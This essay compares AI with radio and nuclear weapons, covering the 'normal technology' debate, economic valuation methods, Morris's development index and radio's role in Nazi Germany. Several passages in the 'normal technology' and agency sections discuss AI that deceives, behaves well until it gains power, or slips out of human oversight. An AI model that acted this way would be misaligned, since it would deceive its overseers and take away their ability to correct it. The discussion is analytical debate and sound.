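Baily and colleagues' list of methods of invention includes the telescope, the DNA sequencer and the corporate laboratory, but neither radio nor nuclear weapons. The bomb is indirectly connected, because their example of "big science" is Oak Ridge, a site in Tennessee that the American government built for the wartime bomb project. The project, rather than the weapon, left behind a way of organising research. Radio waves have a direct claim as a research instrument, since astronomers use them in radio telescopes and medical researchers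 use them in MRI scanners. AI could therefore be a method of invention and still be a technology, and it would not be the first to be both.

When Baily and colleagues wrote in September 2025, they had little reliable evidence on whether generative AI was speeding up science. Early versions of their paper cited a study that seemed to show large gains in materials research, until the study author's university questioned it. Research agents had a mixed record. The makers of The AI Scientist reported that it could generate a publishable paper for as little as $15, but outside evaluators found that five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors and that it had classified well-known ideas as new.

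Mathematics has since provided much stronger evidence. The proofs that mathematicians have found with AI in 2026 show that AI can serve as a method of invention in at least one field. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof requires no laboratory or volunteers, and a computer can check every line.

Much other research is slower to check. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new scientific and social knowledge will often require experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy, and that societies probably won't let the number of these experiments grow quickly. Research on AI itself, which matters most to Harari's prediction that AI will choose which new AIs to develop, falls somewhere between these experiments and mathematical proof. A training experiment needs no volunteers, but it uses expensive computing time and its result may be hard to interpret,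 while a proof checker rejects a faulty step at once.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for treating AI as a tool. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they want people to treat AI as they would any other powerful general-purpose technology, not to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

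Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a sudden advance in the laboratory would change society gradually, because AI does most of its good and harm once people deploy it. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide whether to use the products, and organisations then adapt their work and rules, with each stage taking time.

One of their examples is a hospital program from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied on information that would not be available when a prediction was needed. Another example is self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours.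 Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve in a similar way, because engineers could not safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think we should worry about power rather than "intelligence". Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and people have always used tools to increase it. They expect people who work with AI to keep up with AI alone at most tasks, with exceptions such as chess, where speed is decisive. Researchers who fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, concentrate on giving it the right aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent any system from gaining dangerous power. Engineers can limit a program's access to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs.

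They think normal testing would catch most systems with bad aims. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. A more sophisticated system might behave well until it had power, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem and point out that inspectors can look inside the system. This is the weaker part of the case, because tests on small tasks are least useful against a system that behaves differently when the stakes are higher.

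Several critics argue that gradual effects would not make AI a "normal" technology. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work. If AI gradually takes over much of that too, the post argues, "normal" is the wrong word, even if the change takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to monitoring machines.

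The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts most weight on AI that improves itself. He also argues that evolution need not have brought human abilities such as forecasting to their highest possible level, so AI could go well beyond them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology. They do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles in the outside world. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. One reason to take the footnote seriously is that an AI laboratory can adopt its own improved research tools almost immediately, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator.

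In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treats AI as normal in its effects on jobs but not in its dangers. He agrees that it will affect employment slowly, but he thinks it creates risks that even its developers do not foresee and that governments may need to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, reply that their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company. It depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and they became mainly defensive. The history of slow adoption is therefore poor evidence about AI in the hands of attackers, though it is good evidence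 about AI in offices and hospitals.

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology like electricity and the digital computer, which transformed economies, armies and politics gradually and unevenly. But AI could also become what he calls a revolutionary technology if it replaces human labour in most domains. The closest parallels would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how AI is likely to spread but, unlike them, leaves open whether it could end up doing most human work.

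### AI and nuclear weapons, point by point

Many people who think AI is more than a normal tool compare it with nuclear weapons. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts this comparison only for AI's extreme risks. He compares AI's effect on work with that of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread with that of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. The table compares AI, nuclear weapons and radio on six points.

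| | Nuclear weapons | Radio | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | Yes, by a known mechanism | None of its own | Disputed |
| Rivalry between states | Intense | Moderate: frequencies, jamming, propaganda | Intense over building models, less so over using them |
| Scarce materials | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium | No | Partly: advanced chips |
| Ease of copying | Difficult | Easy | Easy once a model is public |
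| Civilian use | Almost none | Very wide | Very wide |
| Visibility of a single use | Detectable around the world | Detectable by any receiver in range | Usually invisible to outsiders |

Makrehchi argues that AI resembles nuclear weapons in risk because it could cause irreversible catastrophe, for instance through AI agents that act against human aims or through the design of new pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that catastrophe from misaligned AI is "speculative" in a way that nuclear war is not. They think research could show that the true risk from misaligned AI is zero, whereas no amount of research will show that nuclear war cannot happen. They compare the AI risk to an asteroid that, in early 2025, astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more observations settled whether it was on course. But a speculative risk can also turn out to be real, so this distinction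 is more a reason to investigate quickly than to be calm.

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to picturing the danger from AI as a sudden blast. They prefer to compare it with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and make harvests fail far from the war. They see similar chains of damage in AI-made disinformation, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that undermines people's shared sense of reality.

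Comparing AI to nuclear winter describes uncertain, indirect harm better than the image of an explosion does. But nuclear winter would follow a war that everyone had noticed, while the harms attributed to AI in this comparison have no such starting point. Scientists recognised the possibility of nuclear winter only in the early 1980s, almost forty years after Hiroshima, and the worst effects of AI could likewise be ones that nobody has yet described.

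The rivalry between the United States and China over AI seems to resemble the one between the United States and the Soviet Union over warheads. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, for accidents with civilian AI, the better comparison is nuclear power, which produced no arms race. A country that runs its reactors carelessly suffers most of the harm itself, and they expect the same of careless AI. In 2025 they also found a race to develop models but no matching rush to use them recklessly. They deliberately leave out military AI, where the comparison with weapons is strongest.

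AI is much harder to contain than nuclear weapons because of the materials each needs and because models can be copied. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear controls have required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and that they worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. Chips are a partial bottleneck, and the United States restricts their export, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen model can be copied without limit, although running many copies takes many chips. Makrehchi concludes that rules for AI would have to work at "software speed", and treaties modeled on nuclear ones may be too slow for that.

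Strict control does more harm when a technology has civilian uses, because it restricts those uses too. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. They cannot inspect an AI model in the same way, because the same output may serve harmful and harmless purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model that writes a persuasive email. Without information about who will send the email and why, the model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. They would therefore put most defences where the harm happens, in email filters, safer browsers and the firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

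The least discussed difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how visible their use is. Instruments around the world would detect a nuclear explosion, and governments would know within hours that somebody had broken with eight decades of restraint. An AI system that rejects a loan application or writes a false news story leaves no comparable signal. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about social media, whose harms are much harder to trace to a product than those of a faulty car. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that intangible harms and ambiguous uses make leaders less eager to control information technologies, especially when controls would give up a national advantage. States can observe a rule against nuclear use because everyone would know if one of them broke it, so a similar rule for AI would need some way of detecting violations.

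### Whether agency changes the category

Most of these differences from nuclear weapons have nothing to do with agency. A program that is easy to copy, has many civilian uses and works out of sight would be just as hard to control if it acted only on instructions. Agency matters mainly to the extreme risk, because it adds the possibility of a disaster that no person intended. It does not affect whether AI counts as a general-purpose technology, because the three criteria that Baily and colleagues apply (wide adoption, further inventions and continued improvement) do not depend on who makes the decisions.

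Agency affects how large the economic change could be. A translation program that needs a translator to run it makes that translator faster, while an agent that takes the order, translates the text and sends the bill could replace the whole office. Garfinkel's revolutionary case, in which AI replaces human labour in most domains, requires agents that work with little supervision. On the evidence of 2026, agency is a reason to expect a greater impact from AI, not to remove it from the list.

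That would change if AI systems pursued aims that nobody had given them and people could no longer withdraw their access. AI would then be an independent actor, better compared with a rival state than with radio. Makrehchi suggests testing for such a break by asking whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. A model could pass this test while its developers still controlled its computers and permissions, so passing would not by itself make AI an independent actor. But developers could give up that control gradually, for example by letting agents choose the next experiments and checking only the final results, in which case no single event would mark the change.

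## Economic measures and indices of social development

Economists can estimate what a technology is worth without deciding whether it is a tool or an agent. Their two standard methods, social saving and growth accounting, work fairly well for railways and steam engines but less well for things that people get free or hope never to use. Some historians have scored whole societies on several scales, including the power to make war, so nuclear weapons count directly toward a society's score.

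### Social saving and the American railways

Social saving, which is close to nothing for Field's felt-tip pen, has a simple formula:

social saving = (price of the alternative − price of the new technology) × quantity used

Suppose, with invented figures, that a railway carries 10 million tons of grain a year at $3 a ton, and that shipping it by barge would have cost $5 a ton. The social saving is $2 a ton on 10 million tons, or $20 million a year. Economists usually divide the saving by the country's output so that they can compare a railway of 1890 with a computer of 1990.

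The economic historian Robert Fogel tested the belief, once held by many historians, that railways were indispensable to American growth. He imagined the United States of 1890 without them, using boats, wagons and some extra canals to move freight. *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (Fogel, 1962) reported his first findings, and a book followed in 1964. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) gives his estimate of the loss as 2.7% of output, about a year's growth or less at the time.

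Much of that 2.7% comes from farmland, because Fogel assumed that farmers would have abandoned land too far from a river or canal. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, replaced this assumption with an estimate. They calculated the cheapest freight route by rail and water between every pair of American counties, combined these costs into a measure of each county's access to markets, and estimated how much land prices rose as access improved between 1870 and 1890. They found that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that extra canals or better country roads would have made up little of the loss.

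The 60% figure is a fall in the price of land and the 2.7% figure is a loss of yearly income, so they can't be compared directly. Mortgage interest rates averaged about 8%, so a $60 fall in the value of a farmer's land meant a loss of roughly $5 a year. Converted this way, the loss Donaldson and Hornbeck found is 3.2% of output, close to Fogel's 2.7%.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg reached a much larger estimate by studying factories. They found that American manufacturers in the late nineteenth century spent an average of about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of sales. In a perfectly efficient economy, firms would have expanded until the last dollar of sales cost a dollar to produce, but high mark-ups and difficulty in borrowing kept many too small. When a railway brought new customers within reach, these factories grew, and each extra dollar of sales cost less than a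 dollar to produce. Fogel's method leaves out this gain, which adds 5.5% of output to his 2.7%, for a total of about 8%.

Even that figure depends on the United States having the same population without railways. But immigrants came in large numbers because there was land and work for them. If the population is allowed to shrink until workers are as well off as they were with the railways, the loss rises to 27%.

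These results also weaken the old defence that social saving is an upper limit on a technology's benefit. Economists reasoned that the formula assumes people would have shipped the same quantity at the higher price, when they would have shipped less. Hornbeck and Rotemberg show that the limit does not hold if other useful activities would shrink without the technology. They estimate that the railways' annual return to society was 48% of the capital invested in them, and that the railway companies captured only 7% of this return.

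Railways are probably the most thoroughly studied case, with good records of prices and freight, yet estimates of their economic impact range from 2.7% to 27%. Most of the gap comes from economists' different assumptions about what the country would have been like without railways. Estimates for radio or AI rely on worse data, and it is harder to work out what would have happened without these technologies, so there is little reason to expect those estimates to be more precise.

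### Growth accounting and the long delays

Growth accounting breaks down a country's growth into contributions from its parts. In its simplest form, the contribution of one technology is:

contribution to growth = technology's share of the economy × its productivity gain

If a technology accounts for 3% of output and becomes 10% more productive in a year, it adds 0.3 percentage points to that year's growth. Fuller versions of this calculation also include the extra capital that firms buy, such as engines or computers.

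The two methods are more alike than they look. Dividing the social saving by output gives

(saving per unit × quantity) ÷ output = (spending on the technology ÷ output) × (saving per unit ÷ price of the technology)

which is again a share multiplied by a proportional gain. In the grain example, the railway earns $30 million. If the country's output is $1 billion, its share is 3%. The barges cost two thirds more than the railway, and 3% × 0.67 gives 2% of output, the same as $20 million out of $1 billion.

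The formula helps explain why major technologies take so long to appear in the statistics. A new machine that improves by 20% a year but makes up only 0.1% of the economy adds 0.02 percentage points to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Once its share reaches 3%, even much slower improvement has a visible effect.

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity, and information and communication technology had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was long for steam and electricity. In an earlier study of Britain, Crafts found that steam contributed little to growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's engine. For decades, water power was cheaper for mills and mines, until engineers learned to build efficient high-pressure engines.

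Electricity was somewhat quicker. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, and factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a single large motor. American factories made their largest gains in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work. Computers took a few decades too. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

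Growth accounting credits each technology only with what happens in its own part of the economy. It assigns the value of a radio set to the electronics industry and none to electricity, although the set could not have been made without electricity. This omission is largest for technologies that make other inventions easier. Crafts argues that the most important development in the First Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, which raised technical progress in the long run but did little to speed up productivity growth at first. Growth accounting done in 1800 would therefore have measured very little of its effect.

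### What AI may add to growth

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made a well-known early estimate for AI with the same formula. Instead of an industry's share of the economy, he used the share of tasks that AI could profitably perform within ten years, about 4.6% by value, and an average cost saving on those tasks of about 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over a decade. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give this as about 0.07 percentage points a year. They report that Acemoglu thought most of the tasks AI could affect were either of low value or not yet reliably automatable.

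Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It relied on an assessment of what GPT-4 could do in 2023 and on experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants, and the models of 2026 can do far more. The formula still works with new numbers. If AI handled tasks worth 20% of the economy and cut their cost by 30%, the productivity gain would be 6% over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year.

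Other economists had already reached figures of that size from similar data. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from the tasks that GPT-4 could perform, but they assumed wider adoption and a larger share of profitable tasks than Acemoglu did, and arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. Their lowest figure is seven times his. A team at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to output per hour of work in the countries most exposed to it. The Wharton Budget Model, an American forecasting group, projected in the same year that AI would make the American economy only 1.5% larger by 2035. These numbers are not quite comparable, since output per hour also rises when firms buy more machines, but that effect is far too small to explain the differences.

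Karger and colleagues asked five groups for forecasts: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expected 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. Most of the economists forecast more growth than the official projections, but still close to recent rates. The study does not show how much of the difference they attributed to AI.

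The respondents also made forecasts for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030. In the slow one, it writes a good literature review and completes half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it completes almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. A system counted only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance.

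For the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, and the experts as a whole forecast about 4%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% is about 27% larger after 25 years.

Growth of 3.5% has precedents, such as the years after the Second World War, but an economy in which machines outdo people at most physical and mental work has none. In that scenario, the "share" in the formula would be nearly the whole economy. Some theorists expect far faster growth. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled an economy in which such systems push productivity growth above 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. Whether economists are too cautious depends largely on how well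 the delays seen with steam and electricity predict AI's. Those delays arose partly because people had to redesign factories and invent uses one at a time, and AI systems might do some of that work themselves. But they also arose because firms do not scrap working equipment, and firms will behave the same way with AI.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long run came from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. The survey came before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which might raise the odds of the faster scenarios. But if experts mostly disagree about AI's economic effects, better models alone won't lead them to agree.

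### Radio and the value of free things

The same formulas fit radio badly, because statisticians value output mainly by what buyers pay, and listeners in most countries paid nothing for an individual programme. When a soap maker pays for a concert on a station funded by advertising, the national accounts treat the payment as a cost of selling soap. Radio sets, batteries and repairs count as output, but the thousands of hours of listening do not.

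Social saving can put a rough value on them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has 10 million households with a radio, that each listens for 1,000 hours a year, and that the cheapest other entertainment would cost 5 cents an hour. The social saving is

$0.05 × 1,000 × 10,000,000 = $500 million a year

even if advertisers spend only a tenth of that on the stations. Here the old objection to the formula is a serious one, because hardly any family would have bought 1,000 hours of concerts. If each would have bought 100 hours at 5 cents, those hours account for $50 million, and the other 900 hours were worth something between nothing and 5 cents each to the listener. The true value is then somewhere between $50 million and $500 million, and the accounts contain none of it.

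Conventional price indices recorded what people paid for candles, lamp oil and light bulbs, without allowing fully for how much more light each new source gave. In 1996 the economist William Nordhaus calculated the price of the light itself, per lumen-hour (a lumen is a unit of light output). Between about 1800 and the 1990s, the conventional price index for lighting rose several times over, while the price of light fell to a tiny fraction of its original level. By the end of that period, the two measures differed by a factor of roughly a thousand, which amounts to an error of about 3.6% a year.

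Lighting is an extreme case and a small part of household spending, so measures of the whole economy cannot have been wrong by a thousandfold. But radio shows the same problem more clearly, because the good itself was new. In 1910 nobody could buy a concert from a distant city in their own kitchen at any price, so a price index has no earlier price from which to measure a fall.

The formula also cannot be applied to uses of radio that have no wired version, such as wireless at sea and radar, because there is no alternative to price. An economist could instead estimate the value of the ships and lives that wireless saved, but that calculation rests on its own assumptions. Mobile phones are easier to measure because customers pay for the service, and their bills are counted in output.

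National accounts miss much of AI's value to consumers for the same reason they missed radio's. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, according to figures reported by Mediasat. Someone who gets a free explanation of a tax form from AI instead of paying an adviser may even lower measured output while being better off. Use by firms is easier to trace, since it should eventually lead to cheaper goods or higher profits. Growth accounting therefore probably captures the value of AI better in offices than at home, and it captured almost none of the value of broadcasting, which people used mainly at home.

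The social saving method also errs in the other direction, because it gives an hour of wartime propaganda the same value as an hour of dance music. It values both by what people would have paid for a substitute. Economists usually assume that listeners choose what is good for them, so the method cannot measure the harm radio does to people who are not listening.

### Nuclear weapons as a cost

Nuclear weapons appear in economic statistics only as spending. The fullest count for any country is *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 book by a team under Stephen Schwartz. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* gives the book's totals. In 1996 prices, the United States spent $5,481 billion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. The total is $5,821 billion including the future cost of dismantling warheads and dealing with waste.

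The United States spent an average of about $96 billion a year on its nuclear weapons programme for 57 years. *Nuclear Reckoning*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, lists costs beyond the bombs themselves, including deploying and controlling them, defending against other countries' weapons, protecting secrets and compensating victims. According to the review, the whole programme took roughly 29% of the $18.7 trillion that the country spent on its armed forces in those years.

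A figure like this measures what a country gave up for a technology, which may be worth a great deal or nothing. Growth accounting doesn't help, because statisticians generally value military services at what they cost. This makes output equal to cost by definition, so the technology's measured productivity gain is close to zero. A warhead that deterred an invasion adds the same amount to the accounts as an equally expensive one that would have failed to explode.

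Social saving is a little more useful, since the United States had an alternative in larger conventional forces. In the 1950s President Eisenhower's government relied heavily on nuclear weapons, partly because it thought them cheaper than matching the Soviet army in men and tanks. By the audit's figures, the United States spent about $13.2 trillion on its military apart from nuclear weapons. As a rough test, nuclear weapons saved money only if the country would otherwise have spent at least $5.5 trillion more on other forces, an increase of about 41%, to feel equally safe.

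Nobody can say how large an army the United States would have needed in Europe without nuclear weapons. If no state had the bomb, it might have needed a much larger army, or no more than it had. If only the United States had given up the bomb, perhaps no number of tanks would have been enough. The formula also requires a quantity, and there is no unit for feeling safe. Whatever figures are used, the result leaves out both the wars that nuclear weapons may have prevented and the one they may yet cause.

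### Morris's index of social development

Scoring societies on an index instead of counting money avoids some of these problems. The historian Ian Morris built one to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done, and he estimates it for the most advanced parts of the West and the East from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. He insists that a high score is not a sign of moral worth, and it does not mean people are happier.

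The index has four traits: energy capture per person, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. Morris measures organisation by the size of the largest city. For each trait, the society that scores highest in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other society gets points in proportion:

points = 250 × (society's value ÷ highest value in 2000)

In 2000, the average American used about 230,000 kilocalories a day, including food, fuel and materials, which gave the West 250 points. In 1900, people in the leading Western countries used about 92,000 a day, so the West's score for that year was 250 × 92 ÷ 230, or 100 points.

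| Trait | West, 1900 | West, 2000 | Western increase | East, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 100 | 250 | 2.5 times | 113 |
| Organisation | 62 | 156 | 2.5 times | 250 |
| War-making capacity | 5 | 250 | 50 times | 12.5 |
| Information technology | 3.2 | 250 | 78 times | 189 |
| Total | 170 | 906 | 5.3 times | 565 |

The bomb contributes to the third row and radio to the fourth, so this is one of the few measures that put the two side by side. War-making and information technology together account for about two thirds of the Western increase over the century, in almost equal parts. The equal split is mostly a product of the scoring rule, so it is weak evidence that the two technologies mattered about equally. Both traits start near zero and must end at 250, so each has to gain nearly 250 points whatever happened in between.

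Morris gives the traits equal weight because he sees no good reason to favour one, a principle he takes from the anthropologist Raoul Naroll. Other weights would give very different measures of growth. Western development rose 2.5-fold between 1900 and 2000 if only energy and city size are counted, and 61-fold if only war-making and information technology are. The ranking of regions in 2000 also depends on the weights. The East leads on city size because of Tokyo, and dropping war-making would cut the West's overall lead from 60% to 19%.

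The measured increase also depends on the year in which the scale reaches 250. If the leading society of 1900 had received 250 points for each trait instead, the West would have gone from 1,000 points in that year to about 33,000 in 2000. The same underlying estimates would then give a 33-fold increase over the century instead of a 5.3-fold one. War-making and information technology would make up about 96% of the 2000 score, with information technology contributing much more.

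Morris's estimates are also rough: he calls his 50-to-1 ratio for war-making a "guesstimate" and considers 100 to 1 just as plausible. Using 100 to 1 would take only 2.5 points off the total for 1900 on his own scale, but on a scale set in 1900 it would raise the score for 2000 from about 33,000 to about 46,000. His guesses have little effect on his index largely because it gives so few points to everything before the twentieth century's inventions.

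### Where the bomb, radio and AI fall in the index

Morris regards nuclear weapons as far more destructive than any others but measurable on the same scale, because people already state their force in tons of TNT. He notes that the American Eighth Air Force dropped 700,000 tons of bombs on Germany in three years. By 1966 a single Soviet missile could carry a warhead with the force of 25 million tons of TNT, about 35 times as much.

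His ratio for the whole century is only 50 because he counts mobility, supply, training and accuracy as well as explosive power. If explosive power alone decided the score, the gap between the armies of 1900, which had no aircraft, and the arsenals of 2000 would be many thousands to one. Russia had about twice as many nuclear warheads as the United States in 2000, but the United States still gets the top score because of its aircraft carriers, air force and better-equipped troops.

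In 2000, China had nuclear missiles that could reach American cities, yet the index gives the East 12.5 points, a twentieth of the Western total. That ratio may be fair for a conventional war at sea, but it's a poor guide to whether either side would dare to attack the other, which is where nuclear weapons have had most of their effect. The index measures the capacity to destroy, and a country with a small arsenal can deter one with a much larger arsenal despite scoring far lower.

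Morris scores information technology by multiplying a skills score by a technology multiplier. The skills score covers reading, writing and arithmetic, and reaches 100 when every man and woman has full skills. The multiplier reflects the speed and reach of the available technology: 0.01 for everything before electricity, 0.05 for the electrical media of 1900 and 2.5 for the electronic media of 2000. The West scored 3.19 points in 1900, which implies a skills score of about 64, and 100 × 2.5 = 250 in 2000. Better schooling therefore multiplied the result by only about 1.6, while the technology multiplied it by 50.

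Broadcasting came between the two dates. The 50 includes its contribution along with those of television, the telephone, the computer and the internet, and no one can separate it out. Multiplying by literacy also undercounts radio's effect. A population in which nobody can read scores zero whatever technology it has, and Morris says explicitly that purely oral systems score nothing. Yet one of radio's great advantages was that it let people who couldn't read a newspaper follow the news.

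The index ends in 2000, before modern AI, though Morris expected scores of at least 5,000 by 2100. AI would presumably raise the technology multiplier, which could distort the scores. Morris considered using Moore's Law, by which the cost-effectiveness of computing doubles about every 18 months. He rejected it because the West's information score would then fall to almost nothing before 1970, and he thought it ridiculous to call the era of the first moon landing too primitive to measure. Scoring AI by computing power would have the same defect, while scoring it by what people do with it would need the kind of judgement that produced the 50-to-1 ratios.

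### The Industrial Revolution as a yardstick

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy, used one of these scores to study how large a historical change could be. His *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* follows six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, output per person, the share of people living above extreme poverty, energy capture, the share living in democracies, and Morris's war-making capacity. He used the last as a proxy for what technology lets people do, arguing that a society able to fly bombs around the world can also fly passengers and medicine.

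All six measures stay nearly flat for almost three thousand years, then rise sharply soon after 1800. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, was between about $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Life expectancy may have varied by about five years before the Industrial Revolution, and then rose by about 36 years. Muehlhauser concluded that no other transition in recorded history, including the Black Death and the fall of Rome, had nearly as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution.

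He found only one bend in the curves, and it came before radio and the bomb. No new trend begins in the 1920s or in 1945, and the Second World War appears in world population as a small kink. Both technologies could still have been important, because they may have helped to keep the curves rising. But anyone who claims that AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution is predicting a kind of change that appears only once in these measures.

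Muehlhauser assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused most of the change, but admits that this may be wrong. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or on trust and community, which are among the things that radio probably affected most. Before 1800, several of his other series are rough lines through scattered estimates, so they may look smoother than the actual trends.

The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used. Morris found that on a logarithmic scale, development had been rising at an increasing rate for thousands of years, and the period since 1800 was an extreme case of this rather than a complete break. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020) similarly compares the size of the world economy with the time it took to double, and finds that the Industrial Revolution fell almost exactly on the earlier trend. AI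 Impacts calls its analysis "very crude" and has not studied the question in depth. If that is right, a further speed-up from AI would be less of an anomaly than the flat charts suggest.

On the scale of all six measures, even large benefits can look small. Muehlhauser's example is a universal cure for cancer, which would add about 2.8 years to US life expectancy. He thinks AI able to do most human work, or the prevention of a large nuclear war, would very probably matter far more, though he has no precise estimate for either. This puts AI and nuclear weapons in the same class only by their potential impact, which the historical data cannot confirm.

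He also tried to estimate how bad a disaster would have to be to reverse the gains since 1800. The deadliest events he found, the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan, each killed nearly 10% of the world's people within three decades, but neither had a lasting effect on the curves. The worst combination since industrialisation was the First World War and the influenza pandemic that followed, which killed about 4.1%. He multiplied that by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", and suggested worrying seriously about any event that killed 15% of humanity, or about 1.1 billion people in 2017. A nuclear war that killed 100 million would be the deadliest war in history but still fall far below this threshold. If the survivors recovered as they did after 1945, it would cause only another small kink in his curves.

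## Natural experiments on radio, and trials of AI persuasion

Morris's index and Muehlhauser's charts follow whole societies over centuries, so they can't separate radio's effect from everything else that changed in the 1920s and 1930s. Economists have tried to isolate it by comparing places that could receive a station with similar places that could not. Comparing radio owners with everyone else would not work, because early owners tended to be richer and more urban, and might have voted differently even without radio.

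A natural experiment avoids this problem because chance or geography, not choice, decides who is exposed to something. Radio provides many natural experiments, since signals weaken with distance and hills block them. For example, two villages may be equally far from a transmitter, with a ridge in front of only one. Researchers put old transmitter records into engineering software that predicts signal strength from a transmitter's position and power and a map of the terrain. They then check whether places with better predicted reception behaved differently.

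Broadcasters usually place transmitters to reach as many listeners as possible, so distance from a transmitter is not random. Researchers therefore adjust for distance, altitude and local conditions. In a hilly country, the remaining differences in reception depend mostly on whether a hilltop happens to be in the way, which is close to chance.

### Germany, 1928 to 1933

Germany is an especially useful case because control of its radio changed during a run of elections. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) tracks the Nazi vote in more than 900 districts through the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to March 1933. In 1928 German stations broadcast concerts, lectures and weather reports but almost no politics. From 1929 the government broadcast pro-government political news and speeches and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air.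 When Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, he took control of the stations. Nazi officials had appeared on the radio only four times in the previous ten years. In the five weeks before the March election they appeared 28 times, and Hitler alone spoke 16 times.

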